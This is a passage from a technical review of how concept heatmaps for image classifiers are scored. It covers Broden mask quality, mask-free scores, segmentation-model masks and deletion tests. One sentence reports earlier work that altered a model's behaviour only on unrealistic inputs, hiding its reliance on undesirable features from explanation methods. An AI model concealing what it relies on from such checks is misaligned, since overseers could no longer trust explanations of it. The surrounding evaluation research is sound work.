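| Parts, all heads equal | 70.86 | 46.17 | 87.65 |
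| Parts, CHILI | 71.76 | 47.74 | 88.38 |

CHILI scores highest on every measure, but its gain in mean IoU for parts is only 1.57 points, even though it learned its weights from the kind of mask used to score it. Even a blank map would beat its 71.76% pixel accuracy on parts if the average part covers less than 28% of the image, as seems likely for paws and tails.

Average precision, like Choi and Lim's AUPRC, summarises the precision-recall curve. It is higher here for parts than for whole objects, even though the maps for parts overlap their masks less. Perhaps the measure also counts correctly identified background, which would be easy to get right when the part is small. If so, the 88.38% here and the 0.399 on ADE20K are not on the same scale.

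### Maps of absent concepts

Like EPG, NRA and the hit rate, Net2Vec's test cannot detect when a map also lights up in images without the concept. Fong and Vedaldi show a channel in AlexNet's fifth layer that responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows alike. This channel can score well as a map for "cow" even though it also responds to sheep.

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested for this error separately, although they scored whole images rather than maps. They checked whether CLIP gave a concept a higher score in images that contained it than in images of the same class that didn't, such as birds whose tail is or is not visible. On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, the average score was almost the same with the concept (15.58) as without it (15.61). CLIP apparently responds more to the kind of animal than to whether the part is visible.

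They measured how well a score separates the two groups by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On ImageNet, CHILI reached 0.596 and the version with equal heads 0.495. A method can therefore locate a part fairly well when it is present, yet perform close to chance at detecting whether it is present. The test probably makes CLIP look somewhat worse than it is because, as Kazmierczak and colleagues note, images without the concept are more often close-ups, which tends to raise their scores.

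AUPRC could reflect both errors if it included pixels from images without the concept, because high heatmap values on those pixels would count as false positives and lower the precision.

### The same concept in different images

In CE-FAM's best-of-four test, the map for "head" can come from different channels in different photographs, so the score doesn't show whether any one channel tracks the concept consistently. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) measures this consistency separately. Its model also applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP's patches, with 8,192 latents, of which about 12 are active in each patch. The paper scores the model on PartImageNet, which has masks for parts of objects, and on COCO-Stuff, which labels both objects and backgrounds such as grass.

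Locality, their measure of localisation, takes each labelled region in each image and finds the latent that overlaps it best. Consistency requires one latent to do the job across images. For a label $l$ and a latent $c$,

$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\max_{c}\;\frac{1}{|I_l^c|}\sum_{x\in I_l^c}\mathrm{IoU}_{c,l}(x)$$

where $L$ is the set of labels and $I_l^c$ the set of images in which the label is present and the latent active. In locality, the maximum is taken separately for every image, before averaging.

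CFM scores much higher on locality than on consistency, with 44.3% against 15.3% on PartImageNet and 44.5% against 13.1% on COCO-Stuff. Nearly every labelled region has some latent that overlaps it fairly well, but the latent usually changes from one image to the next. Consistency also has a loophole, since it leaves out images in which the latent is inactive, much as mean NRA leaves out missing maps.

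A third measure, impurity, is the entropy of a latent's activation shares across the labels in an image, with unlabelled pixels counted as background. It is 0 if all the activation falls on one label and rises as the activation spreads. CFM scores 0.333 on PartImageNet, about the same as a 90% and 10% split between two labels (0.33 with natural logarithms). On COCO-Stuff it scores 0.539, equivalent to a split of 77% and 23%.

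Impurity is computed within each image and then averaged, so a latent that activates only on a dog in one photograph and only on a car in the next gets a perfect score. A latent that activates only on the background also gets a perfect score.

Wittenmayer and colleagues also tested different versions of the autoencoder, all trained on ImageNet. The first three scores are for PartImageNet, and the last column is the C²-score, which uses no human masks.

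| Version | Locality | Consistency | Impurity (lower is better) | C²-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 12 latents active per patch | 43.4% | 15.4% | 0.338 | 0.561 |
| 128 latents active per patch | 50.2% | 13.1% | 0.332 | 0.550 |
| Older type of autoencoder (L1 penalty) | 48.0% | 2.8% | 0.688 | 0.315 |
| Without smoothing across similar patches | 43.2% | 11.8% | 0.219 | 0.442 |

Locality rises when more latents are active, probably because the maximum is then taken over more candidates. The older autoencoder scores better on locality than the standard version, yet almost none of its latents follow the same part from image to image. CE-FAM's best-of-four test had the same problem because it also used the mask for selection, but here the selection is among thousands of latents. Impurity is misleading for a different reason, since it favours the version without smoothing, which is less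 consistent.

### Scoring without human masks

The C²-score comes from FaCT, a concept-based method presented at NeurIPS 2025. FaCT objects to the assumption that the concepts a model learns match human expectations. A classifier might have a single concept for "wheel on a road" or "fur at the edge of a face". An accurate map of that concept would score badly against human masks, as would an accurate map for a classifier that recognises trains by their rails.

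Instead of masks, the C²-score uses DINOv2, a vision network trained without human labels. DINOv2's internal values tend to be similar for image regions that show similar things. Wittenmayer and colleagues use the score to measure whether a concept's maps fall on similar regions in different images, and they include it to avoid a bias towards the parts that a dataset happens to label.

Mask-based and mask-free scores do not always agree. Wittenmayer and colleagues report that CFM beats an earlier autoencoder, MSAE, on locality, consistency and impurity, but that the two perform similarly on the C²-score. (MSAE has no maps of its own, so for this comparison a separate method traced its concepts back to pixels.)

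Scoring with a network also introduces its own bias. CFM smooths CLIP's values across patches that DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, treats as similar, so part of its C²-score may reflect agreement between DINO and DINOv2. Smoothing also raises consistency on human masks, from 11.8% to 15.4%, so the improvement cannot be only an artefact. The training data also affect the score. The main version of CFM, trained on captioned web images, scores 0.465, while the version trained on ImageNet scores 0.561 on ImageNet.

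The strongest argument for masks is that they let us check whether a map matches the concept's name. CE-FAM presents its map with a word, and the user will read "head" as a claim about heads. If the map always falls on necks, its C²-score could be excellent and the explanation would still be false. Lucieri and colleagues found an error of this kind in photographs of faces, where their maps for "sideburns" marked beards in general and never sideburns specifically. The dataset had no masks, so they found the error by looking at the maps.

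Some mask-based scores do not test whether a latent is named correctly. In CFM, a latent that responds to baked potatoes was labelled "Inspiron", a brand of laptop, until the naming procedure took related concepts into account. Locality, consistency and impurity are the same under both names, because they are computed on the best-fitting latent regardless of its name. EPG and NRA, as used on Broden, start from the name.

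FaCT's objection therefore applies most strongly to using masks to judge unnamed concepts. For named concepts, a mismatch with the mask is informative, but it may mean that the name is wrong, the map is misplaced, or the model's version of the concept differs from the human one.

### Single channels against combinations

Net2Vec gives the clearest evidence that combining channels helps, because it compared single channels with combinations using the same network, masks and metric. The gain was two- to fourfold for networks trained with labels and five- to sixfold for networks trained without them. Weighted combinations also did better overall in CE-FAM's comparison, but not on colours, where Kuroki and Yamasaki suspected noise from unneeded channels.

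Fong and Vedaldi's results count against that explanation. In AlexNet's fifth layer, performance peaked at 8 channels for parts and materials and at 16 for objects, but at 128 for colours. For some colours, a weighted combination of channels scored up to four times as high as the best single channel. Fong and Vedaldi fitted their weights to masks, whereas CE-FAM derives its weights from gradients of a concept score, so combinations that locate colours well may exist even if CE-FAM doesn't produce them. These results come from a late layer of one old network, so they don't settle the question for ResNet50, where lower layers matter more for colours.

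The other studies provide less evidence on the question. Lucieri and colleagues compared ways of drawing a map but included no single-channel baseline. Kazmierczak and colleagues showed that weighting attention heads is slightly better than adding them up equally, but did not show how the best single head would do. The single latent in Choi and Lim's test is already a combination rather than a single channel, because the autoencoder computes it as a weighted sum of 1,024 values inside CLIP.

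The figures cannot be lined up into a ranking of methods either, even where the metric has the same name.

| Study | Masks | Use of masks before or during scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucieri and colleagues | Circles around drawn markers | None for the maps; top 2% of pixels kept | Best average IoU 26% |
| Choi and Lim | ADE20K categories | Latents matched to categories on training images | AUPRC 0.399 |
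| Kazmierczak and colleagues | Parts in ImageNet | Heads weighted on training images | Mean IoU 47.74% |
| Wittenmayer and colleagues | PartImageNet | Best latent chosen for each region scored | Locality (IoU) 44.3% |

The 47.74% comes from one map per named part, while the 44.3% comes from the best of thousands of unnamed maps, so the two figures are not directly comparable. None of the three recent studies uses CE-FAM as a baseline. Comparing CE-FAM with autoencoder latents would require fixing a latent for each Broden label in advance, scoring both methods on the same images, and counting missing maps as misses.

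## How reliable the Broden masks are

Scoring a heatmap against a mask assumes that the mask is correct. In Broden, people drew the masks for objects, parts and materials without a common standard, and a program produced the masks for colours.

### Outlines and resolution

The object and part masks come from ADE and the two Pascal datasets. According to the paper that introduced ADE, *Scene Parsing through ADE20K Dataset* (2017), a single annotator outlined and named the contents of its images. When the same person annotated 61 of them again six months later, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. If the second set of outlines were scored as concept maps against the first, they would get an EPG of roughly 0.82 and an IoU of roughly 0.70. So even a careful person would not get a perfect score, but inconsistent outlines can't explain an EPG as low as CE-FAM's 0.233 on objects.

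Broden's material masks come from OpenSurfaces, for which crowd workers outlined surfaces, mostly in photographs of interiors. A "wood" heatmap is therefore tested on floors and cupboards much more often than on trees or boats.

The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released for building Broden shrinks the photographs to squares of 224, 227 or 384 pixels. At 224 pixels, a lamp post 10 pixels wide in a photograph 1,000 pixels wide shrinks to about 2 pixels. The masks appear to have half the width and height of the image, which would be 112 by 112 cells for the 224-pixel version. This hardly matters for a cat's head 40 pixels across, but an eye 6 pixels across would be only 3 cells wide. Heatmaps from a deep layer have cells 32 pixels wide, so they introduce much more error than the masks do.

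When merging the sources, Bau and colleagues combined labels by English word, so a "leg" mask may show a cat's leg in one photograph and a table's in another. They excluded 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car", but this doesn't separate two meanings of the same word.

### Visible but unlabelled

If a visible concept has no mask at all in an image, the test skips it there, and the method's score doesn't suffer.

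The problem arises when a concept's mask in an image is incomplete. Suppose a photograph shows two wooden tables, each covering 10% of the image, and only one has a "wood" mask. A map that covers both tables evenly is correct, but half its value lies outside the mask. It scores the same as map B earlier, with an EPG of 0.5 and an NRA of 0.71. With four such tables and one mask, the scores drop to 0.25 and 0.41, and the map no longer counts as a hit. A map that covers only the labelled table scores 1 on both measures. Incomplete masks therefore favour methods that find only some of the concept.

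This probably affects part masks the most, because the sources label parts only for some objects. Pascal-Part covers the twenty object classes of the Pascal challenge, which include people, cats and horses but not elephants. In a photograph of a person riding an elephant, the "head" mask would cover only the person's head, and a heatmap that also highlighted the elephant's head would lose most of its score.

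There seems to be no estimate of how often this happens in Broden. Checking a few hundred photographs by hand would give one.

Gaps in Broden's vocabulary are a separate problem. Bau and colleagues show a channel that a person described as "horizontal lines" but their method named "crosswalk". They warn that a channel scores badly if it responds to something people recognise but Broden doesn't label. This matters less for EPG, NRA and the hit rate, which score the map produced for a given label.

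### Ten colours in every photograph

Kuroki and Yamasaki count 651,776 colour annotations in 63,305 images, an average of 10.3 of the eleven colours per image. Few photographs show ten colours that a person would name, so many of these masks must be very small.

The cause is the labelling procedure, which names the colour of every pixel, following research by van de Weijer into how people perceive colours. The released code includes what looks like a conversion table for this step, which suggests that the name depends only on the pixel's own value. If so, the shaded side of a red car may be partly labelled "brown" and "black", and a blurred edge between two objects may produce a thin line of "grey" or "pink". Bau and colleagues mention no minimum number of pixels per mask.

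The published reference areas for NRA also suggest that mask sizes are very uneven. If 10.3 colours shared each image equally, every mask would cover 9.7% of it, and the formulas for the ideal and random curves would give areas of 0.275 and 0.081. Kuroki and Yamasaki report averages of 0.197 and 0.051 for colours. Uneven sizes lower both areas. For example, three colours covering 30% each and seven sharing the remaining 10% would give about 0.20 and 0.07. The random area of 0.07 is still higher than the reported 0.051, but the formulas also overestimate the random area for the other concept types.

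The table shows the scores when a colour's mask has just 100 pixels in a 224-pixel image. In each row, the map evenly covers exactly the area where these pixels lie, which is about the best a smooth map can do. Ties are in random order.

| Where the 100 pixels lie | EPG | NRA | Hit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together in one patch | 1.0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Scattered over 10% of the image | 0.02 | 0.39 | No |
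| Scattered over half the image | 0.004 | 0.12 | No |
| Scattered over the whole image | 0.002 | 0 | No |

A deep layer cannot reach even the value in the first row. If the pixels form a 10 by 10 square, the sharpest peak that ResNet50's last block can produce has an EPG of about 0.08.

Every method will therefore almost certainly miss the scattered masks, and each of these masks counts as much as a mask of a blue sky. If half the colour masks were scattered, no method could have a hit rate for colours much above 0.5. The low colour scores in *CE-FAM* are partly due to the masks, but it is impossible to tell how much without the distribution of mask sizes. Repeating the comparison without colour masks that cover less than, say, 1% of the image would show how much the masks lower the scores.

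The colour masks do have one advantage, an exact chance level for EPG. Every pixel has exactly one colour name, so if a method ignored the colour word and produced the same map for every colour in an image, its EPGs for those colours would add up to 1. Over the whole dataset, such a method would average 63,305/651,776, or 0.097, whatever its maps looked like.

In the best-of-four test with ResNet50, CE-FAM has an EPG of 0.169 for colours, CLIP-Dissect 0.156 and WWW 0.098. CE-FAM's score is 1.7 times the chance level, compared with roughly three times for objects and parts. WWW's score is about the chance level, so its maps seem to do no better than maps that ignore the word, although the chance level may differ for the particular colours it matched to a channel.

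### Broden+

Xiao and colleagues reworked Broden into Broden+ for *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018). They wanted to train one network to recognise scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures together, and Broden had too many rare and overlapping labels for that.

Xiao and colleagues merged similar labels across the sources and kept only objects that appear in at least 50 images and cover at least 50,000 pixels in total. Parts had to appear in at least 20 images, and they removed inconsistent objects and parts by hand. Among materials, they combined labels with few examples, such as stone and concrete, and dropped those that appeared in fewer than 50 images.

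The original minimum of ten images is low for scoring concept maps. If a method's true hit rate for a concept is 0.3, the rate measured on ten images has a standard error of 0.14, so results for individual rare labels are mostly noise. The noise also affects the published averages if Kuroki and Yamasaki averaged by label within each type.

Kuroki and Yamasaki used the original Broden dataset. Switching to Broden+ would remove the rarest labels and some duplicates, but incomplete masks would remain because Broden+ corrects the list of labels, not the outlines. Broden+ also has no colour labels, so it does not fix the scattered pixels.

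### An audit of a repackaged Broden

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, October 2026) reports that some Broden labels are wrong. The paper's method measures how much a classifier relies on a concept by hiding the concept and recording how far the class score falls. The paper compares this method with older ones that need example images of each concept, which it takes from a "concept bank" based on Broden. The bank has 170 concepts, each with a set of images that should show the concept and a set that should not.

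Because their early results were inconsistent, they checked whether the vision-language model SigLIP could tell the two sets apart. For each concept, they sorted the images by how closely each one matched SigLIP's representation of the concept's name. They expected to find concepts that SigLIP couldn't represent, but when they looked at the images for the worst-performing concepts, they found that the labels were wrong.

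They dropped 27 of the 170 concepts, or 16%:

- **Scenes and textures:** bathroom, bedroom, dining room, street, blotchy
- **Facial features:** eye, eyebrow, mouth, beak
- **Other objects and parts:** apron, cap, awning, air conditioner, loudspeaker, clock, mouse, can, jar, drinking glass, candlestick, figurine, faucet, knob, handle, bumper, inside arm, outside arm

The three scores exclude the five scenes and textures. The list has no colours or materials. Many of the other 22 concepts are small things, such as eyebrows and knobs, whose masks would cover only a few pixels.

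The audit examined a repackaged concept bank made of image crops, so it does not directly measure errors in the original masks. If the repackaging cropped the wrong part of a photograph, an image labelled "eyebrow" could contain no eyebrow even though the original mask was correct. This would be most likely for small concepts, which fits the list. But an error in the original labels would produce the same result, and Tokas and colleagues did not trace the bad images back to their masks.

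The 16% figure could also be too low even for the concept bank, since they inspected only the concepts on which SigLIP did worst. They list the affected concepts but don't report what share of the images was wrong for each. It's also unclear how many concepts they went on to use, as the main text mentions 103 and the appendix 143.

A direct audit of the masks would be fairly simple. For each label, people would look at a random sample of masks overlaid on the original photographs and judge whether each outlined region shows the concept and whether the mask misses any other instances.

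### Masks drawn by segmentation models

Promptable segmentation models outline whatever a text prompt describes, so they could add missing masks to Broden or replace it. Tokas and colleagues used such models for COCO-Stuff, a dataset without masks for most Broden concepts. They used a detector called Grounding DINO to search each photograph for all 143 concepts and draw boxes around what it found, then used the Segment Anything Model (SAM) to turn each box into a mask. They treated these masks as ground truth.

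The detector's thresholds were set by comparing its boxes with human annotations in 1,000 COCO images. The best of 16 settings had a mean IoU of 0.67. This check used only concepts that share a name with one of COCO's 80 object classes, such as "dog", so it provides little evidence about the detector's accuracy on parts or colours. It tested the boxes but not the final masks.

More worrying is that these models may outline something that isn't there. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, tested this with CAFE, a set of 2,146 edited photographs published in May 2026. In each photograph, an image generator changed one thing about an object or its surroundings but left its outline in place. There are three kinds of edit:

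- **Surface:** a suitcase gets a giraffe's pattern. The correct prompt is "suitcase" and the misleading one "giraffe".
- **Setting:** a teddy bear sits in the snow. The correct prompt is "teddy bear" and the misleading one "polar bear".
- **Material:** a dove becomes a crystal sculpture. The correct prompt is "amethyst crystal" and the misleading one "living dove".

Human reviewers discarded more than 95% of the generated images. They kept an image only if at least two of three experts agreed that the edit was reliable and the prompts made sense.

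The table shows how often each system accepted the misleading prompt, meaning it returned a mask with confidence above its threshold. The last column shows how well the masks for correct prompts match the annotation, where 100 is perfect.

| System | All edits | Surface | Setting | Material | Mask quality, correct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 21.2% | 10.3% | 7.9% | 66.3% | 65.4 |
| OpenSeeD | 14.9% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 63.3% | 41.3 |
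| OWLv2 with SAM | 23.6% | 7.0% | 25.5% | 62.7% | 49.5 |
| YOLO-World | 47.6% | 18.7% | 70.5% | 89.6% | 47.6 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 94.5% | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 60.3 |
| SAM 3 with checks by GPT-5.5 | 13.5% | 8.1% | 12.0% | 29.2% | 75.1 |

Most of the wrongly accepted masks lay on the edited object. SAM 3 accepted 21.2% of all misleading prompts, and 20.5% of all misleading prompts produced a mask on that object. The outline can therefore look convincing even when the name is wrong, although Liang and colleagues count a mask as on the object if its IoU is at least 0.3, which is a low threshold.

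Grounded SAM 2 has the second-best mask quality among the systems without extra checks, but it produces a mask for almost any misleading prompt. Tokas and colleagues used an earlier pipeline of the same design and searched every photograph for all the concepts without knowing which were present. Some of their ground-truth masks may therefore mark things that only resemble the concept.

Having GPT-5.5 check SAM 3's masks more than halved the errors on material edits, but for changed settings it raised the share of misleading prompts accepted from 7.9% to 12.0%.

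Liang and colleagues designed the prompts to mislead, so these percentages aren't error rates for ordinary photographs. They also edited only one object per image, so the test doesn't cover crowded scenes. But the material edits test nearly the same distinction that Broden's material labels require, between an object's shape and its material. A model that mistakes a crystal dove for a living one might also mistake a plastic floor with a printed grain for wood.

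The risk is much smaller if people decide which concepts are present and the model only draws the outlines, because the model would then rarely receive a misleading prompt. Mask quality would still be a limitation for materials, since SAM 3's mask quality with correct prompts is only 43.8 on the material edits, compared with 71.7 when only the setting changed.

Machine-made masks also need to be independent of the method under test. OCCAM takes its regions from SAM 3, so SAM 3 masks would match those regions even where both are wrong. CE-FAM could benefit indirectly, because it learns its concepts from a model trained on images and captions. If that model and the segmentation model both confuse rails with trains, a misplaced "rail" map would match a misplaced mask and score well.

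## Whether a well-placed map is a better explanation

Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. In one photograph, the boat covers 10% of the image and the water 50%. A map that faithfully shows the classifier's evidence for the class "boat" is bright on the water and dark on the boat. The table compares this map with two others that do not depend on the classifier. Pixels with equal values are ranked in random order.

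| Map scored against the "boat" mask | EPG | NRA | Does the map change if the classifier switches from water to hulls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's evidence, spread evenly over the water | 0 | −0.27 | Yes |
| The same value everywhere | 0.10 | 0 | No |
| A perfect outline from an outside segmentation model | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |

The only map that says anything about the classifier gets the lowest scores.

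Real classifiers make such mistakes. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) cites earlier findings that image classifiers can fail to recognise a cow on a beach and can label green hills without any sheep as a "herd of sheep". It also points out that a classifier may use only part of an object, whereas IoU favours maps that cover all of it. NRA inherits this bias. If the classifier recognised boats by their masts alone, a faithful map might resemble the earlier map A, a small spot inside the mask with an EPG of 1.0 and an NRA of 0.09.

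Mask-based scoring can again be defended on the grounds that each map is labelled with a concept. A map labelled "boat" that highlights water is misleading, whatever the classifier relies on. CE-FAM also gives each concept a contribution to the prediction. For the classifier in the example, CE-FAM would ideally produce a "water" map on the water with a large contribution and a "boat" map on the boat with a small one. Both maps would match their masks, and the contributions would still show that the classifier relies more on the water than on the boat.

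This works only if the classifier's channels carry separate information about boats and water. CE-FAM computes its "boat" map from the channels that raise the concept score for "boat". If none of them respond to hulls, the score can only come from the water, and the map will highlight the water. The low EPG would then be a good reason to doubt the label, but a badly drawn map would get the same EPG. The ambiguity is greatest on ImageNet-S, where the concepts are the classifier's own classes.

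### Tests with a known answer

One way to distinguish bad maps from classifiers that rely on unexpected evidence is to build a task where the evidence can only be in one place. Arras and colleagues used computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the explanation method draws a saliency map for its answer. The objects lie at random positions, so pointing at the centre doesn't help, and the background contains no clues.

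The test set has 10,000 scenes with 3 to 10 objects each. For 39,761 simple questions, the answer depends on a single object, whose mask comes directly from the program that rendered the scene. The network answers 98.2% of these correctly. In a second set of 100,000 questions, several objects can matter, and about half of the questions ask for counts or comparisons. Even the designers of the scenes could not define a single set of relevant objects for each question, so they made several masks under different assumptions.

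Arras and colleagues scored the maps with "relevance mass accuracy", which is the same as EPG, and "relevance rank accuracy". For a mask of $K$ pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the map's $K$ highest pixels that lie in the mask. They say neither measure requires a map to cover the whole object. That is true of mass accuracy, but map A would have a rank accuracy of only about 0.18, because most of its top $K$ pixels would be zeros ranked in random order.

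The table gives the mean mass accuracy for simple questions that the network answered correctly. The last column includes only target objects with more than 1,000 pixels.

| Saliency method | All | Large objects |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
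| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |

Zhang and colleagues devised the pointing game to evaluate excitation backpropagation. The plain gradient measures how much the answer's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and integrated gradients add up these measurements along a path from a blank image to the real one. Integrated gradients beat the plain gradient by 0.22 across all objects, but the plain gradient is slightly ahead on large ones. Object size can therefore change how methods rank, even in a test with a known answer.

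The settings matter as much as the choice of method. Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method on the benchmark and reported the one that scored best there. Integrated gradients scored 0.27 instead of 0.71 when they used black as the blank image, as the method's inventors had.

They also checked whether the masks contain the evidence. An object's colour is visible only on the object itself, whereas its shape might also show in its surroundings. Restricting the test to colour questions raised the scores of the three best methods by at most 0.02, so the network apparently uses the target object to answer the other questions too.

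Grad-CAM, whose formula CE-FAM uses, was one of the two worst methods, below even a simple variant of the plain gradient. Arras and colleagues attribute this to the step that averages the gradient over all positions. Each channel then has a single weight for the whole scene, so two objects that activate the same channels both light up, even if the question concerns only one of them. This is less of a problem for concept maps, because a "head" map should light up on every head. The result is a reason to test CE-FAM's maps the same way, but it does not show that they are equally poor.

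These scenes rule out the boat problem by design. They can therefore show whether a method finds evidence that is on the object, but not where a classifier of ordinary photographs finds its evidence. They also test saliency maps for answers rather than maps for named concepts.

Two other tests with generated images come closer to testing concept maps. Arras and colleagues describe an earlier dataset of synthetic flowers, apparently the an8Flower dataset mentioned above, in which the class depends mainly on the colour of the petals or the stem. The maps are still for classes, but they can be compared with masks of these parts. Lucieri and colleagues scored maps for the concepts themselves, using imitation skin lesions. However, they knew only where each marker lay, not what the network used to detect it. If some markers tend to appear together, a network could infer one from another.

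A known-answer test for CE-FAM would need two classifiers trained on different sets of generated scenes. Only the water would predict the class "boat" in the first set, and only the hull would in the second. If both classifiers represent both concepts, a good explanation would place the "water" map on the water and the "boat" map on the boat in each case, but "water" would contribute more for the first classifier and "boat" more for the second. An evaluator could check the maps against masks and the contributions against the design of the scenes.

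### Removing the concept from the photograph

In ordinary photographs, one can remove the region that a method highlights and see whether the prediction changes. Russo and colleagues did this for OCCAM and CE-FAM, using photographs from Broden. They deleted each concept's region, filled the gap with LaMa, an inpainting model that generates plausible content from the surroundings, and ran the classifier again.

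This test measures the classifier's response, whereas OCCAM's localisation scores depend mostly on the segmentation model. The outline of a boat may come from the segmentation model, but the drop in the prediction after the boat is removed comes from the classifier. For the classifier that relies on water, replacing the boat with water should leave the prediction nearly unchanged, while removing the water should lower it.

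If $s$ is the classifier's score for its original prediction and $s_i$ the score after removing concept $i$, the drop in per cent is

$$100\cdot\frac{\max(0,\;s-s_i)}{s+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Russo and colleagues report the average drop over all concepts removed from an image, the largest drop, and the largest change in log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$, and they keep changing when the probability itself is already close to 0 or 1. The comparison covers 15,380 images for each classifier. Each cell gives the value for CE-FAM, then the value for OCCAM.

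| Measure | ResNet50 | ResNet18 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop (%) | 44.2 / 47.2 | 49.1 / 51.8 | 46.2 / 49.7 |
| Largest drop (%) | 84.1 / 93.9 | 87.8 / 95.9 | 87.0 / 96.2 |
| Largest change in log-odds | 3.37 / 4.57 | 4.80 / 6.56 | 5.08 / 6.76 |

OCCAM does better on every measure. A change of 4.57 in log-odds lowers a probability of 0.90 to about 0.09, while a change of 3.37 lowers it to about 0.24. But the average drops differ by only about three percentage points, which is small given how rarely CE-FAM's maps match the Broden masks. A region can miss the annotated concept and still contain much of what the classifier uses.

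The larger gap in the largest drop might have nothing to do with the quality of the regions, because the largest drop tends to increase with the number of regions a method removes from an image. If every removal lowered the score by a random amount between 0% and 100%, the average drop would be 50% regardless of the number of regions, but the largest drop would average 83% with five regions per image and 94% with fifteen. Those values are close to the ones for ResNet50. The results table does not give the number of regions per image, so it does not rule out this explanation.

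Region size is another confound, because deleting most of a photograph lowers almost any prediction, whatever the deleted part shows. Russo and colleagues excluded regions that cover at least 99% of the image, but a region that covers 90% still counts, and they did not adjust the drops in prediction for size.

The effect of size is visible in an automatically written OCCAM report that summarises the removals for one class of bird. According to the report, removing "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" or "plumage" causes very large drops, while removing "beak" or "eye" causes very small ones. The report's conclusion is that the classifier isn't mainly using the beak or the eye. But removing the macaw also removes its beak and eye, whereas removing the eye leaves the rest of the bird in place. The same pattern would appear if the classifier used every part of the bird equally.

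A simple control would be to delete a random region of the same size and subtract the drop in score this causes. It would also correct a bias in the formula, which counts any rise in the score as a drop of zero. If a meaningless edit lowered the score by 20% half the time and raised it by 20% the other half, the reported average drop would be 10%.

Removing one concept at a time can also miss evidence that the classifier uses. If it predicts "boat" whenever an image contains a hull or water, then removing either one from an image with both changes nothing, and both concepts appear irrelevant. In a separate experiment with vision-language models, Russo and colleagues ranked concepts by their effect relative to region size and removed up to three together. With CLIP ViT-L/14, accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.26 after one deletion and to 0.08 after three. With SigLIP, it fell from 0.78 to 0.29 and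 then to 0.14. They conclude that SigLIP spreads its evidence more widely, which is possible, but here too deleting random regions of equal size would show how much of the fall is due to losing so much of the picture.

### Artefacts of the removal

The inpainting itself may also affect the prediction. Russo and colleagues check this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the internal values that a reference network computes for two sets of images. The FID between original and edited photographs was 0.76 on Broden and 1.20 on ImageNet-S. They take these low values to mean that the drops are caused by removing the concepts.

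FID cannot fully support that conclusion, because it compares the averages and spread of whole sets of images. If most removed regions are small, most edited images remain almost identical to the originals, and a few badly damaged ones barely affect the score. It also doesn't measure whether a particular classifier is sensitive to a blurred patch where a face used to be. Comparing FID and the drops separately for small and large regions would be more informative.

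Large regions are the hardest to fill. To remove the water from the boat photograph, the inpainting model must generate half of the image, and it might generate more water because the boat and shore remain. The prediction would then stay high, and the water would wrongly appear unimportant.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) rejects deletion tests altogether, including those with inpainting. It objects that nobody knows how to remove a concept completely without affecting others. It also objects that an edited image may be unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's response to it may reveal little about how it handles real photographs. The paper cites earlier work that exploited this weakness by changing a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, which hid the model's reliance on undesirable features from explanation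 methods that use such inputs.

Their case rests on argument and earlier studies of saliency maps. They ran no deletion tests of their own, so they give no estimate of how large the errors are for inpainted photographs. Inpainting should at least produce more realistic inputs than grey or black patches do. OCCAM's drops still have some value, but a difference of three percentage points between two methods is too small to rely on without controls.

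### Overlap and deletion side by side

A fairer deletion test removes the same pixels for every method. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, ran this test on three concept bottleneck models. They drew a Grad-CAM map for each concept, such as "black beak", kept the brightest area, and measured its overlap with an annotated box around the part. Then they set the pixels in that box to zero and recorded how much the concept score fell. If the model relies on the beak to detect "black beak", the score should fall a lot.

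Jeon and colleagues compare their model, LCBM, with two older ones. LfCBM learns its concepts without human labels, and VLG-CBM also uses boxes from an object detector in training. They also took the concepts that contributed most to each prediction and asked the language model GPT-4o whether these were present in the image. Precision is the share of these concepts that GPT-4o marked as present.

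Each cell below gives the mean IoU in per cent, the fall in the concept score after deletion (on a scale from 0 to 1), and the precision in per cent.

| Dataset | LfCBM | VLG-CBM | LCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 28.3 / 0.110 / 44.7 | 22.7 / 0.086 / 68.2 | 29.7 / 0.177 / 76.6 |
| Animals (ImageNet) | 26.3 / 0.059 / 57.8 | 23.8 / 0.013 / 75.7 | 28.6 / 0.098 / 76.1 |
| Cars (Stanford Cars) | 18.2 / 0.037 / 59.3 | 11.7 / 0.073 / 68.9 | 30.4 / 0.156 / 65.5 |
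| Skin diseases (Fitzpatrick17k) | 35.3 / 0.164 / 46.8 | 22.1 / 0.104 / 50.5 | 36.9 / 0.273 / 53.3 |

Overlap and deletion give the same winner in eleven of the twelve comparisons between two models on the same dataset. The exception is the two older models on cars, where LfCBM's maps overlap the boxes better but deleting the boxes affects VLG-CBM twice as much.

The sizes of the differences agree less well. On birds, LCBM's IoU is 5% higher than LfCBM's, while its fall after deletion is 61% larger. So a small gain in overlap can accompany a large change in what the model depends on.

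The agreement is more convincing because one of LCBM's loss terms directly trains its maps, pulling a quantity almost identical to Grad-CAM towards the image patches that match the concept. Good overlap alone might therefore mean only that the model had learned to produce good-looking maps, but the deletion test shows that its concept scores also depend more on the right pixels.

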